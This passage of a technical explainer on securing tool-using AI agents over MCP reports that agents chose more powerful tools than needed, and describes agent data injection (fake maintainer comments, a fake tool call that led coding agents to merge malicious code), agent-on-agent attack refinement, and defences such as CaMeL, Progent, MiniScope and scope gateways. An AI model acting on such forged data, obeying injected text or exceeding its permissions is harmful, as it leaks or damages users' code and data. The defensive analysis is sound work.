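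Choi and colleagues also tested an attack that contains no instructions to the agent. Suppose the employee asks her assistant to apply the fix that the project's maintainer recommended. The tracker returns a list of comments, supplying each author's name alongside the text the author wrote. An attacker writes a comment whose text imitates this format, so that it looks like the end of one comment followed by the start of another from the maintainer. An ordinary program would still parse it as one comment, because the tool marks the attacker's punctuation as plain text. A language model reads the format less strictly and may treat it as two. If it does, the assistant applies the attacker's fix as if the maintainer had recommended it.

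Choi and colleagues call this agent data injection. Of their 108 attacks, 49.1% succeeded against the same undefended GPT-5.2 agent. In a separate test of reading structured data in the common JSON format, the attacks succeeded between 31.3% and 43.3% of the time against six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The imitation didn't have to be exact, since attacks that replaced JSON's quotation marks with dollar signs still succeeded 38.8% of the time on GPT-5.2.

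The attack also worked on real products. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI each ran a command from a comment falsely attributed to a maintainer. In another attack, the description of a proposed code change included a fake tool call and result. The agents took this as evidence that they had already reviewed the code, and merged a malicious change without looking at it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports.

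All six models date from the second half of 2025, and all three companies have released newer ones. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, some of the newer models resisted poisoned tool descriptions much better, but those attacks consisted of instructions, so the improvement may not carry over to false data. A low rate on a fixed set of attacks is also weak evidence of how a model would fare against an attacker who keeps trying. For its August demonstration, Tenet used one AI agent to attack another. The attacking agent learned from each refusal what wording the target might accept, and revised its text until it succeeded (SecurityWeek).

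### Filtering what goes in and out

A filter can examine tool results before the model reads them or check calls before the host sends them. Choi and colleagues compared several defences on the same GPT-5.2 agent. The table shows how often the 108 data attacks succeeded:

| Defence | How it works | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Searches incoming text for injected instructions | 50.0% |
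| AlignmentCheck | Uses a model to judge whether each action fits the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Separates planning from carrying out the plan | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Adds an unpredictable code to the names of data fields | 28.7% |
| Progent | Restricts tool calls by policy | 22.2% |

The differences between the top rows are tiny. Each of the 108 attacks accounts for almost one percentage point, so the result for the filter in the second row is within one attack of the result with no defence. The filter detected none of the data attacks and about a third of the instruction attacks. AlignmentCheck did little better because the agent's actions fit the user's request and only the data behind them was false.

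Random field names are a promising defence for server operators. If the tracker labels its author field `author_f7x9k2` and changes the code every time, an attacker can't easily write a convincing second comment. In the separate test of JSON data, this cut the attack success rate from 31.3–43.3% to at most 3.0% and hardly reduced accuracy for most models. The defence failed more often in the full agent test, mainly where the agent processed a whole list. If the employee asked for the total of all her payments, the agent included a false payment even though that payment's field names had the wrong code. Sentry might use a similar method to make its own guidance harder to imitate, but an agent that trusts the text of the report itself could still be misled.

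Removing all suspicious punctuation from outsiders' text also worked on JSON data, where at most 3.0% of attacks succeeded. But web addresses and file paths contain the same characters, and accuracy without any attack fell from 81–85% to 68–72%.

A filter can check what an agent sends out for the data an attacker wants. In August 2025, GitHub began checking calls to its MCP server for passwords and keys when the calls involved public repositories (GitHub, 2025). This would stop an agent from publishing an access token in a pull request, but it wouldn't have stopped the leak in Invariant Labs' experiment, because a salary doesn't have a recognizable format.

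Tenet's remedy, a set of configurations called Agent-JackStop, blocks connections to any address that isn't on an approved list. The agent then can't download the attacker's package, and a malicious program already installed can't send data to the attacker's server. According to Forkast, the settings also block access to folders where developers keep credentials and require approval before any command runs. They cover only Cursor and Claude Code, and they limit the damage from an injection but don't prevent the injection itself. Data can still leak through an approved channel. If an agent is allowed to send email, for example, an injected instruction can make it include private data in a plausible message (*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025)).

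Invariant Labs proposed a simpler rule for GitHub that limits an agent to one repository per session. An agent that has read issues in the public repository can't open a private one. The rule is easy to enforce and would have stopped that attack, but it would also stop an agent from comparing two repositories for a developer. The employee's request about the release needs three services, so her assistant couldn't fulfill it under an equivalent rule for services.

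### Asking the user to confirm

An employee who reads the confirmation screen could notice that her code is being stolen, because the screen would show an email to an unknown address when she had asked only for a summary. Claude Desktop asked users to confirm each call by default when Invariant Labs ran its experiment, but the researchers note that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

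Users can approve the wrong action even when they read the confirmation message carefully. When Choi and colleagues attacked Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, they made it click a different button from the one it intended. The confirmation message mentioned a click but didn't identify the button. The three coding agents did show the command they were about to run and their reasons for running it. But they had based those reasons on the false comment, so the user saw a plausible explanation that the maintainer had recommended this fix. She could have found out otherwise only by checking the comment in the tracker herself, which was work she had given to the agent.

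Confirmation therefore works best when the attacker's action looks different from what the user asked for. It is weak in cases like Sentry's, where a developer asks for a fix and sees a command presented as one. A second model doesn't necessarily help the person confirming either. AlignmentCheck referred 14 of the 108 data attacks to a person, but for 13 of them it gave a reason unrelated to the attack.

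### Making the plan before reading the data

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, assumes that anything a model reads may mislead it, and limits the consequences. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the design divides the work between two models and an ordinary program. The first model, the planner, receives the user's request but no untrusted data, and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The second model extracts information from untrusted data but has no tools. The ordinary program, an interpreter, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

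Suppose the employee asks for a summary of this week's bugs. The planner might write this, with invented tool names:

```
bugs    = search_issues(created="this week")
summary = ask_reader("Summarize these bug reports", bugs)
show(summary)
```

The interpreter fetches the reports, including the one with the stranger's request for the code. The second model reads that request, but even if the request completely deceives it, the model can only return a misleading summary. The plan contains no call that reads code or sends mail, and nobody can add one after the planner has finished. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which analyses such designs mathematically, also states that an injection cannot add a call.

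Separating the models is not enough when the user's own request involves sending something. Suppose she asks the assistant to send the latest code changes to whoever is handling the login bug:

```
report  = read_issue("login bug")
address = ask_reader("Find the email address of the person
                      handling this bug", report)
changes = read_code_changes("main")
send_email(address, changes)
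```

The stranger now adapts his attack by adding a comment to the bug report that claims he has taken over the bug and gives his own address. The second model treats the comment as true and returns that address. The plan hasn't changed, and the employee asked for the `send_email` call, but the code would go to the stranger.

CaMeL deals with this by attaching labels to every value. The labels record where the value came from and who may read it:

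| Value | Source | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `report` | The tracker, including outsiders' text | Anyone with a tracker account |
| `address` | The second model, working from `report` | Anyone with a tracker account |
| `changes` | The code repository | The company's developers |

The interpreter keeps the labels, so neither model can alter them. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a small function that receives the name of the tool, its inputs and their labels, and either allows or denies the call. The company could set a policy that a message may go only to people who are allowed to read all of it. The stranger isn't one of the company's developers, so the interpreter would not send him the code. It would still send the code to the colleague who is really handling the bug. The stranger could at most get the code sent to the wrong developer.

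The company could instead forbid sending anything to an address that comes from an untrusted source. Nikolaou and colleagues give a similar rule as an example. This rule is easier to write because it doesn't need a list of who may read what, but it would block messages to the genuine colleague as well as to the stranger. If the tracker stores the responsible person in a separate field that only employees can change, the plan could take the address from there without using a model, but someone would have to decide that the field is trustworthy. Garby (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, points out that systems of this kind often relax their guarantees to stay usable, and that reviewers need to examine those exceptions.

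Labels that follow only the data don't show when untrusted text determines whether a call takes place. Suppose the plan emails the code changes to the company's outside security auditor if the bug report describes a security problem. The auditor's address comes from the employee, and the auditor may read the code, so both inputs pass. But a stranger can decide whether the email goes out by what he writes in the report. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* concludes that such labels are not enough for every plan. CaMeL's strict mode also tracks which data determined whether a call took place.

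### The cost in completed tasks

Choi and colleagues tested three versions of CaMeL against their data attacks, again with GPT-5.2. With the two models separated but no tracking of data, 25.0% of attacks succeeded. The second model extracted false values, much as it did from the stranger's comment above. Normal tracking lowered the rate only to 23.1%. The researchers traced this to a bug that dropped the labels when the second model extracted a value, and reported it to CaMeL's developers. In the example, `address` would have lost the label linking it to the tracker, so a rule against untrusted addresses would have let it through. In strict mode, no attack succeeded.

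Strict mode was the only defence in the study that stopped every attack, but the agent completed far fewer tasks with it. Without any attack, the agent completed 35 of 96 tasks (36.5%) in strict mode, compared with 83 (86.5%) with no defence. Progent and random field names reduced task completion much less, to 81.4% and 83.3%, but let through more than a fifth of the attacks.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), published in October, assesses CaMeL more favourably and calls its performance loss comparatively modest. It relies on evaluations in which CaMeL was much more secure than simpler measures, such as marking untrusted text or giving the agent fewer tools. It also predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning. Both assessments may be right, because the loss depends on how strict the rules are. Choi and colleagues also extended CaMeL's policies to cover the final answer shown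 to the user, which may have added to the loss. However, comparing settings by performance loss alone is unfair if the one with the smaller loss also lets more attacks through.

Better planning should help with tasks such as the employee's email, but not with tasks whose steps are in the untrusted data, a limit that *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes. The request to fix Sentry's unresolved errors is one such task, because the planner can't choose the steps before anyone has read the errors. It can safely have the second model read them and explain them to the developer, but then she has to make the repair herself. If the agent lets the error reports determine which commands it runs, the guarantee no longer holds.

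CaMeL checks its rules only just before each call, so a long task may fail at the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues avoid some of this wasted effort by adding a check of the whole plan before it starts. Their program works through the possible paths, and if one breaks a rule, it gives the planner a description of that path so that the planner can write a better plan. For the employee's request, even before the assistant opens the bug report, the program could reject a plan that takes the address from the comments. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

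A system can also ask the user instead of refusing. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) argues that researchers should judge these defences by how much an agent can do on its own, as well as by how many tasks it completes. An agent that asks about every blocked call may finish most of its work but has little autonomy. Labels could at least make the question more useful by telling the employee that her assistant wants to send company code to an address that came from an outsider's comment, instead of just asking her to approve an email.

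MCP doesn't provide this kind of tracking, so each assistant's developers have to build it. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the July revision generally moved security enforcement from the protocol to developers and the machines at either end. Labels are also of little use if they disappear when one agent hands its work to another, as happened with Seer's recommendation. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* examines a design in which each agent treats outside content that arrives through a tool as untrusted, even if another agent handled it first. A coding agent built that way would not have trusted the attacker's fix just because Seer recommended it.

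## Tools and tokens with more permission than the task needs

An injected instruction can do only what the assistant's permissions allow, so narrower permissions limit the damage even when the model is completely deceived. Permissions can be too broad in three places.

A token may carry more scopes than the task needs, such as permission to delete bug reports when the employee only wants to list them. Smithery's hosting token had this fault, because it controlled running machines as well as stored images. A server program may also be able to do more than its tools require. The bug tracker's server needs to contact the tracker, but if it runs as an ordinary program on the employee's laptop, it can also read her files, and no scope on her tracker token prevents that. Several tools may together allow something that none of them allows alone, as when an agent can read strangers' reports, read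 code and send mail.

Agents also use excess permission when nobody is attacking them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios. Six of the agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

### How a client chooses its scopes

When the employee first connected her assistant to the tracker, the server's refusal included the hint `scope="issues:read"`, and the assistant requested only that. Under the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol authorization specification, servers "should" send this hint but don't have to. Without it, the client requests every scope listed in the server's metadata file. Suppose the tracker's file looks like this:

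```
{ "resource": "https://mcp.tracker.example",
  "authorization_servers": ["https://auth.tracker.example"],
  "scopes_supported": ["issues:read", "issues:write",
                       "issues:delete", "project:admin"] }
```

The employee has asked which bugs are open, and her assistant now asks for permission to delete them and to administer the whole project.

The protocol's maintainers intend `scopes_supported` to contain only the scopes needed for basic functions. Requesting all of them would then do little harm. But the field's name suggests a complete list, and the maintainers' security guidance describes publishing every scope as a common mistake.

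### Permissions that build up

If the assistant later needs a scope it lacks, the server should refuse the call and name what is missing:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
  scope="issues:write",
  resource_metadata="https://mcp.tracker.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource"
```

The client then goes through what the specification calls step-up authorization. It adds the missing scope to those it has requested before, sends the user to the consent page again, and retries the call with the new token. With a server that sends precise hints, the employee's token might grow like this:

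| Day | What she asks for | Scope the server demands | Scopes in the token afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | List the open bugs | `issues:read` | read |
| Tuesday | Comment on a bug | `issues:write` | read, write |
| Thursday | Delete a duplicate report | `issues:delete` | read, write, delete |
| Next Monday | List the open bugs | None | read, write, delete |

On the second Monday, she makes the same request as a week earlier, but an instruction hidden in a bug report can now make the agent delete other reports. She approved each added permission, and each was needed at the time. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing each call correctly from keeping to least privilege over time.

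Combining the scopes makes sense because the server only has to list those needed for the current operation. A client that requested only those would gain permission to comment but lose permission to read. Combining them also means the server doesn't have to keep a record of what each client already has. But these reasons only justify keeping a scope while the employee still needs it. The step-up procedure doesn't include a way to give a scope back, although under the guidance servers should accept tokens with fewer scopes. A client's developers could therefore have it drop `issues:delete` after Thursday's task, but the employee would then see another consent page the next time she deletes something.

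### The reasons for asking for everything

The Model Context Protocol security guidance gives two reasons for letting clients fall back to requesting all of a service's scopes. General-purpose clients usually don't know enough about a service to choose among its scopes, and repeated requests for consent annoy users. The guidance argues that the authorization server and the user can choose the right permissions on the consent page, which reduces friction and still follows least privilege.

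The last part of this is hard to accept because, under the specification's own rule, clients should request only the scopes necessary for their intended operations. The guidance begins its discussion of scopes with an attack in which a server lists every scope, the client requests them all, and a thief obtains the resulting token. Leaving the decision to the consent page helps only if the employee can refuse individual scopes there and understands them. The guidance also warns that users abandon consent pages that list too many permissions.

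*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) gave five language models a list of the calls in a plan and the scopes that permit each call, and asked for the smallest sufficient set of scopes. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found it in 70–83% of cases, and the two open-weight models in only 20–34%. An ordinary program solved the same problems exactly, using the same published information. Scope names can also be misleading. In Outlook, `Mail.Read` isn't a narrower version of `Mail.ReadWrite`, although it looks like one. This suggests that a client needs to know which scopes permit which calls, which it can't learn from scope names alone.

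Lack of knowledge also can't explain why companies request too much for services they have chosen in advance. Zhu and colleagues examined the connectors that ChatGPT and Claude offered for popular services, and compared the permissions each requested with the minimum for its advertised tools. Six requested too much:

| Connector | Methods the requested permissions allowed | Methods under the smallest sufficient permissions |
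|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Gmail permissions allowed it to change and delete messages, although its interface offered only reading. Claude's extra Google Drive permission was optional. These findings come from a December 2025 paper, so the companies may have changed the settings since.

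The concern about repeated prompts is more convincing, but there are ways to reduce them without asking for every permission at once. The guidance recommends that a server name the scopes for the current operation and related scopes commonly used with it. If the tracker's server did this in its first refusal, the employee might get permission to read and comment in one step, without permission to delete. The guidance also allows the server to add any scopes it expects the client to need soon. That comes close to bundling unrelated privileges to avoid later prompts, which the guidance also lists as a mistake.

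### Server programs that can do too much

Even a token with only the permissions the task needs limits only what the assistant can do in the upstream service. Someone has to examine the server program's code or run it to find out what the program itself can do.

*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, March 2026) describes a tool that combines static and dynamic analysis. The static analysis searches Python code and tool descriptions for signs of capabilities such as running commands, writing files or contacting the network. The dynamic analysis runs the server in an isolated container and sends it hostile inputs, while a monitor in the operating system records which programs the server starts, which files it touches and which connections it makes. The tool then calculates a risk score and recommends restrictions. For a server that reads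 financial reports, for example, it recommends limiting the container's file access to the reports folder.

The researchers tested the tool on 491 samples from MCPTox, the collection of poisoned tools, and on nine deliberately vulnerable servers built by other developers. The static part flagged 367 of the samples (74.7%). It detected both servers written in Python but none of the seven in JavaScript, a language it could not analyse. The dynamic part detected all nine servers.

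These results are weak evidence of how many public servers have excessive capabilities, because the researchers did not survey any. They also tested no harmless servers, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. This matters especially for the dynamic part, where five of the JavaScript servers all scored exactly 60.7 despite having quite different faults, from outdated packages to a misleading name. The monitor may have been reacting to something they had in common, such as the normal activity of a JavaScript program starting up.

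The tool rated 92.3% of the MCPTox samples as low risk and the rest as medium, even though all of them came from a benchmark of attacks. Whether a capability is excessive depends on the server's purpose, since a server for running commands has to run commands. The tool can list what a server is able to do, but a person still has to decide which of those capabilities its purpose requires. That decision is easy for the tracker's server on the employee's laptop, which needs a connection to the tracker and no access to her files, and a container can enforce both.

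### Tools that are unsafe together

Reviewing tools one at a time misses flaws that arise when they are used together. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, November 2026) gives the example of a server with two tools. One runs commands but rejects dangerous ones, such as the command for deleting files. The other writes text to a file. An attacker can have the second tool write a script that contains the forbidden command, then have the first tool run the script. The first tool doesn't reject the script because it checks only the text of the command it receives, which is the name of a file.

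Ordinary program analysis follows calls from one function to another, and here neither tool calls the other. The connection exists only when a model or a user chooses to run them in that order. Zha and colleagues therefore built a system, SCAN-MCP, that looks for possible connections:

1. It finds each tool in the server's code and extracts the part of the program that carries it out.
2. A language model identifies where outside data enters each tool and which dangerous operations the tool performs.
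3. For every ordered pair of tools on the server, the model judges whether the first could produce something that the second uses, such as a file, or make the second possible.
4. A program keeps only chains of up to four tools that begin with untrusted input, end with a dangerous operation and pass data along at least one link.
5. The model writes a test for each remaining flaw and states what effect the test should have.

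The researchers collected the servers between April and July 2025 from GitHub and four marketplaces. After they removed duplicates, dead links and servers without tools, 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools remained. SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports of flaws, of which 8,422 (31%) involved a chain of tools.

The researchers drew a random sample of 100 servers, balanced by marketplace and programming language, and tested all 150 reports about them on isolated virtual machines. They confirmed 124 reports (83%), including 105 of the 130 about single tools and 19 of the 20 about chains. They then tried to produce the same 19 effects using only the last tool in each chain and failed every time, which is good evidence that the combination caused the harm.

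However, the confirmed chains came from only nine servers. The sample of 100 servers also had only 20 chain reports, while the full collection had about 83 per 100 servers. Servers with 50 or more tools produced 31% of all chain reports but none of those in the sample. The high confirmation rate may therefore not hold for the other 8,402 reports, and Zha and colleagues warn against treating the total as a count of real vulnerabilities.

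SCAN-MCP also misses flaws. With its filters turned off, it produced 369 more reports for the same 100 servers, 44 of them genuine. The same language model, run without most of SCAN-MCP's other components, found 44 single-tool flaws that SCAN-MCP had not reported, though it was right only about half the time.

In one confirmed attack chain, an agent using a server that controls a web browser opened an attacker's page, clicked a button to choose a file, and uploaded a private file from the computer. Browsing, clicking and uploading are all normal browser actions. The maker of one widely used server of this kind first said the problem was outside its security scope, but about two weeks later it changed how the server handled uploads.

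SCAN-MCP examines only tools on the same server, so it would not find the combination of tracker, repository and mail that endangers the employee's code. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* outlines a design that could cover such cases. It sets an upper limit on each role's permissions, narrows them to the current task, and prohibits certain combinations.

### MiniScope: the smallest set of scopes

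The employee's requests change from hour to hour, so no fixed set of permissions can be minimal for all of them. MiniScope, which Zhu and colleagues built, works out the permissions for each request. It sits between the agent and the services and holds the user's credentials.

Before it handles any requests, MiniScope reads each service's documentation to learn which scopes permit which methods. The agent then submits a plan of the calls it wants to make, and MiniScope solves this problem:

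```
minimize    the total cost of the chosen scopes
subject to  at least one chosen scope permits each call in the plan
```

The cost of a scope is the number of methods it allows. Taking the narrowest scope for each call doesn't always give the best answer. Suppose the plan is to read a bug report and its comments, and the tracker offers these invented scopes, the first two of which have no methods in common:

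| Scope | Permits the planned call to | Total methods allowed |
|---|---|---|
| `issues:basic` | Read the report | 6 |
| `comments:basic` | Read the comments | 7 |
| `reports:read` | Do both | 9 |

The narrowest scope for each call would give 6 + 7 = 13 methods. MiniScope would choose `reports:read`, which allows 9.

If the user hasn't already granted the chosen scopes, MiniScope prompts her to allow them once, for the session, or always, or to refuse. It checks every call against the scopes she has granted and attaches the real credential only if the call is allowed. Session permissions expire when the session ends, so they don't build up from week to week as in MCP's step-up procedure, but "always allow" permissions still do.

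Counting the methods a scope allows is a crude measure of its danger. It rates a scope with one method that deletes a repository as less dangerous than a scope with ten methods for reading. Zhu and colleagues let developers substitute another measure. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) says that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether there is only one best solution. MiniScope also treats two scopes as equivalent if they allow the same methods on different data, so it may not distinguish a scope for public calendar events from one for the user's own.

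Zhu and colleagues guarantee that MiniScope allows no call beyond the granted permissions. They measured how much it slows agents down and how often users must confirm requests, but not how many attacks it stops or how many tasks agents complete with it. On synthetic requests for ten real services, MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. A simulated security-conscious user faced a quarter as many prompts as they would have if each method had required a separate decision.

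MiniScope relies on those prompts to stop the attacks. In the paper's example, a user asks her agent to reply to an email, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent changes its plan, MiniScope asks for permission to send and delete, and the user refuses. A less attentive user might well approve both, because she would be expecting a request for permission to send. And if the user had already granted permission to delete, MiniScope would have allowed the deletion without asking, because it doesn't protect against misuse of permissions she has granted.

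### Progent: rules for each call

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that least privilege applies at several levels, including which tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs a tool, and which arguments the tool receives. MiniScope applies it to groups of methods. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also controls the arguments.

Suppose the employee asks for a summary of issue 418 in the repository `app`. Before the agent reads anything from outside, a language model turns her request into rules such as these, simplified here:

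```
allow read_issue     when repository = "app" and number = 418
allow read_comments  when repository = "app" and number = 418
```

Before a tool runs, Progent checks the call against the rules without using a language model, and blocks any call that no rule allows. If an instruction in the issue makes the agent try to send an email, the call fails, and the agent receives an error and a reminder of the original task.

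Some tasks need more permission as they proceed. If issue 418 refers to issue 402, the policy model might propose a rule that allows reading 402 too. The model has now seen outside text, so an attacker may have influenced it. Progent therefore passes the proposal to an SMT solver, a program that can determine whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The solver looks for a call that the new rules would allow and the old ones would block. If there is none, the new rules are no broader than the old ones, and Progent applies them automatically. Otherwise, the change needs approval from a person or a setting chosen in advance.

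Progent reduced the share of successful attacks on agents using GPT-4o from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. Only 6% of the rule changes on AgentDojo expanded permissions, so a person would have had to approve few of them.

In these main tests, though, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. The results therefore depended on the policy model writing sensible rules, not on the solver's guarantee. Keeping the initial rules fixed was enough to reduce the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. No attack succeeded when a security-conscious person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion. The researchers left out two AgentDojo attacks that trick an agent into choosing the wrong hotel from several legitimate ones, because Progent isn't designed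 to stop them.

Other researchers have had less success with Progent, which let through over a fifth of Choi and colleagues' false-data attacks. *PACE* (2026), which proposes a competing design, reports a comparison on three models. *INFUSE* (2026) tests 200 combinations of attack and task on each of five models.

| Test of Progent | Successful attacks, without → with | Effect on completed tasks |
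|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, AgentDojo | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same |
| *PACE*, one model | 30–48% → 1–3% | 63% → 58% |
| *PACE*, two other models | 98–100% → 35–69% | 74–76% → 63–64% |
| *INFUSE* | No clear change | Down by 64–75% on three of four models |

The last result is Progent's worst, but it applies only to the researchers' own adaptation, which worked at the level of a command shell. One shell tool can do almost anything, so rules based on tool names and arguments may work poorly for it. The false-data attacks probably got through because the calls they caused fitted the user's request. Progent works best when an attack requires a tool that the task doesn't.

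### Summarizing one issue

A stranger wrote issue 418 and hid instructions in it. Suppose first that the employee's assistant is connected only to the code repositories, some of which are public, and has no other tools. What the instructions can achieve depends on its token:

| Injected instruction | Full token | Read-only token | Read-only token for `app` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change or delete code | Works | Blocked | Blocked |
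| Publish private code in a public repository | Works | Blocked | Blocked |
| Read the company's other private repositories | Works | Works | Blocked |
| Read the rest of `app` | Works | Works | Works |
| Put a false statement in the summary | Works | Works | Works |

The read-only token makes the biggest difference, because the stranger can no longer damage anything or use the repositories to send data out. But if the assistant can also send mail, the stranger can have it email him code from any private repository. The token limited to `app` reduces that loss to one repository. The Progent rules above would prevent the loss, since they allow access only to issue 418 and its comments and block mail.

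None of these limits stops the false statement. Suppose the issue describes a crash serious enough to delay Friday's release. An attacker who wants the flaw to reach customers adds a comment claiming that the developers have confirmed a fix. The assistant reads the issue, as it should, and tells the employee that the problem is solved, so she lets the release go ahead. The log shows only permitted calls to read the issue and its comments. The comment could instead recommend a harmful command as a workaround. If the employee runs it herself, it runs with her permissions, not the assistant's. Shi and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks on an agent's text output and attacks that need no more permission than the task itself.

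In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents resist attacks that corrupt the task itself. In one of their 90 cases, an agent settles a customer's claim for a damaged item. The official order record authorizes a refund of $899.99, but the customer's evidence cites a false policy that would raise it to $1,074.99. The agent has to issue a refund in either case, so the attack only needs to change the amount. In 38 of the 90 cases, the harm was in free text, such as the body of an email.

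Across five models, these attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time without a defence. The seven defences tested included Progent. With a defence that restricted tool calls by policy, 15.4% of attacks still succeeded. The policy had little to block because the attacks generally used tools that the task required. In every case, the user's request specified which source the agent should rely on for the decision.

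## One gateway and one company policy for all tools

MiniScope and Progent control one agent at a time, so each assistant's developers would have to add them separately. A company whose employees use several assistants may prefer to write its rules once and have a gateway apply them to every assistant's calls.

### One call through a gateway

Suppose the employee's company puts a gateway in front of the tracker, the repository and mail, with these invented rules for the tracker:

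```
allow  search_issues, read_issue  for all employees
allow  update_issue               for developers, in project "app"
deny   delete_issue               for every agent
```

She asks her assistant to label bug 418 as a release blocker. The call goes through these steps:

1. The assistant sends the call to the gateway with a token whose audience is the gateway. The token identifies the employee and the assistant.
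2. The gateway looks up `mcp.tracker.example` in the company's list of approved servers and refuses the call if the server is missing.
3. It compares the tool and its arguments with the rules. The headers added in July 2026 give the tool's name, but the gateway has to read the body of the request to check the project.
4. It obtains a token for the tracker. It can't forward the assistant's token, because MCP forbids token passthrough.
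5. It sends the call to the tracker, returns the result and writes a record:

```
time:         2026-12-04 10:42:07
call ID:      7f3a...
user:         employee-204
agent:        release-assistant
server, tool: mcp.tracker.example, update_issue
arguments:    project "app", number 418, add label "release-blocker"
decision:     allowed by rule 2
```

An ordinary program can do all of this without a language model. The rules apply even to an assistant whose developers never thought about permissions, and the record exists even if the tracker's MCP server keeps no logs.

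### Microsoft's internal rules

Microsoft has described how it governs MCP for its own staff. Before a server goes on the approved list, its owner must declare which tools it offers, what data it touches, how callers sign in and where it runs. Reviewers check that its tokens are short-lived and that its code contains no credentials. They then connect to it as a client, save its tool descriptions, test it for prompt injection, and confirm that destructive actions trigger a request for consent.

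Once a server is running, agents can call only the tools on an allowlist, whatever the model outputs. Clients get the user's approval before any call that writes, deletes or changes settings, and they compare each tool's description with the approved version. Outside servers receive only the part of the conversation they need. If something goes wrong, security staff can block an agent's changes while still letting it read, slow down a single client, or use a kill switch in the client or the gateway.

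Microsoft's account is unclear about how much of this is in place. Microsoft writes that there are "no direct calls and no blind spots", but in the same passage it only recommends that remote servers sit behind the gateway. It says that every tool call carries a correlation ID, a label that links the entries for one call in different logs, but elsewhere says that it is still working toward end-to-end logging with these IDs. It describes finding servers on employees' laptops as part of a "goal state" and automatically blocking unknown servers as part of an "ideal state". Microsoft reports faster reviews and fewer unapproved servers but gives no figures. Its account is therefore better evidence of what a large company thinks it needs than of how well the design works.

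### Company-managed sign-in, message by message

In the fourth step above, the gateway needed a token for the tracker. Under MCP's normal sign-in, the employee would have to approve the connection on a consent page, and do the same for every other server. Parecki (2025) points out in *Client Registration and Enterprise Management in the November 2025 MCP Authorization Spec* that the employee's company would not know about these connections. Its identity provider, the service where employees log in to all their work applications, records her login to the tracker but not the link between the tracker and her assistant.

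In company-managed sign-in, the company's identity provider controls which clients may reach which servers. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), a draft internet standard, describes this method, which is also called Cross App Access. MCP has adopted the method as an optional extension. The first example leaves out the gateway and uses a company identity provider at `login.company.example`.

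The employee logs in to her assistant with her company account. The identity provider gives the assistant an ID token, a signed statement that she has logged in to this particular application. The tracker shouldn't accept that token, because its audience is the assistant. The assistant therefore asks the identity provider to exchange it (dots mark shortened values):

```
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.company.example

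audience=https://auth.tracker.example
&resource=https://mcp.tracker.example
&scope=issues:read issues:write
&grant_type=...:token-exchange
&subject_token=eyJraWQi...
&subject_token_type=...:id_token
&requested_token_type=...:id-jag
```

The assistant also has to prove its own identity, which the example leaves out. The identity provider checks that it issued the ID token to this assistant, then applies the company's policy. Parecki's example of such a policy is whether the engineering department may use Claude to access Asana, a project-management service. If the answer is no, the assistant gets nothing to present to the tracker. If the answer is yes, the identity provider may still remove some of the requested scopes. It then signs an identity assertion with contents like these:

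```
{ "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "sub": "employee-204",
  "aud": "https://auth.tracker.example",
  "client_id": "assistant-at-tracker",
  "resource": "https://mcp.tracker.example",
  "scope": "issues:read issues:write",
  "jti": "9e43f81b...",
  "iat": 1796380800,
  "exp": 1796381100 }
```

The fields name the company's identity provider, the employee, the tracker's authorization server, the assistant's client ID at the tracker, the MCP server and the permitted scopes. The last three lines give the assertion a unique number and a lifetime of 300 seconds. The assistant presents the assertion to the tracker's authorization server:

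```
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.tracker.example

grant_type=...:jwt-bearer
&assertion=eyJhbGci...
```

The authorization server verifies the assertion's signature, checks that the assertion is intended for this server, and confirms that the client making the request is the one named in it. The server then applies its own policy and returns an ordinary access token. The employee sees no consent page, and the MCP server works as before. The authorization server should not issue a refresh token, because the assistant could use it to keep its access without going back to the identity provider. *Identity assertion*, in the Model Context Protocol's Python SDK documentation, explains that the identity provider controls how long access lasts by deciding whether to issue the next assertion.

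That SDK also avoids the mistake that exposed its other OAuth clients in 2026. The developer has to name the tracker's authorization server in the program, and the client never takes the destination for the assertion from the MCP server. A malicious MCP server therefore can't redirect the assertion to an attacker.

### What the employee and the tracker gain and lose

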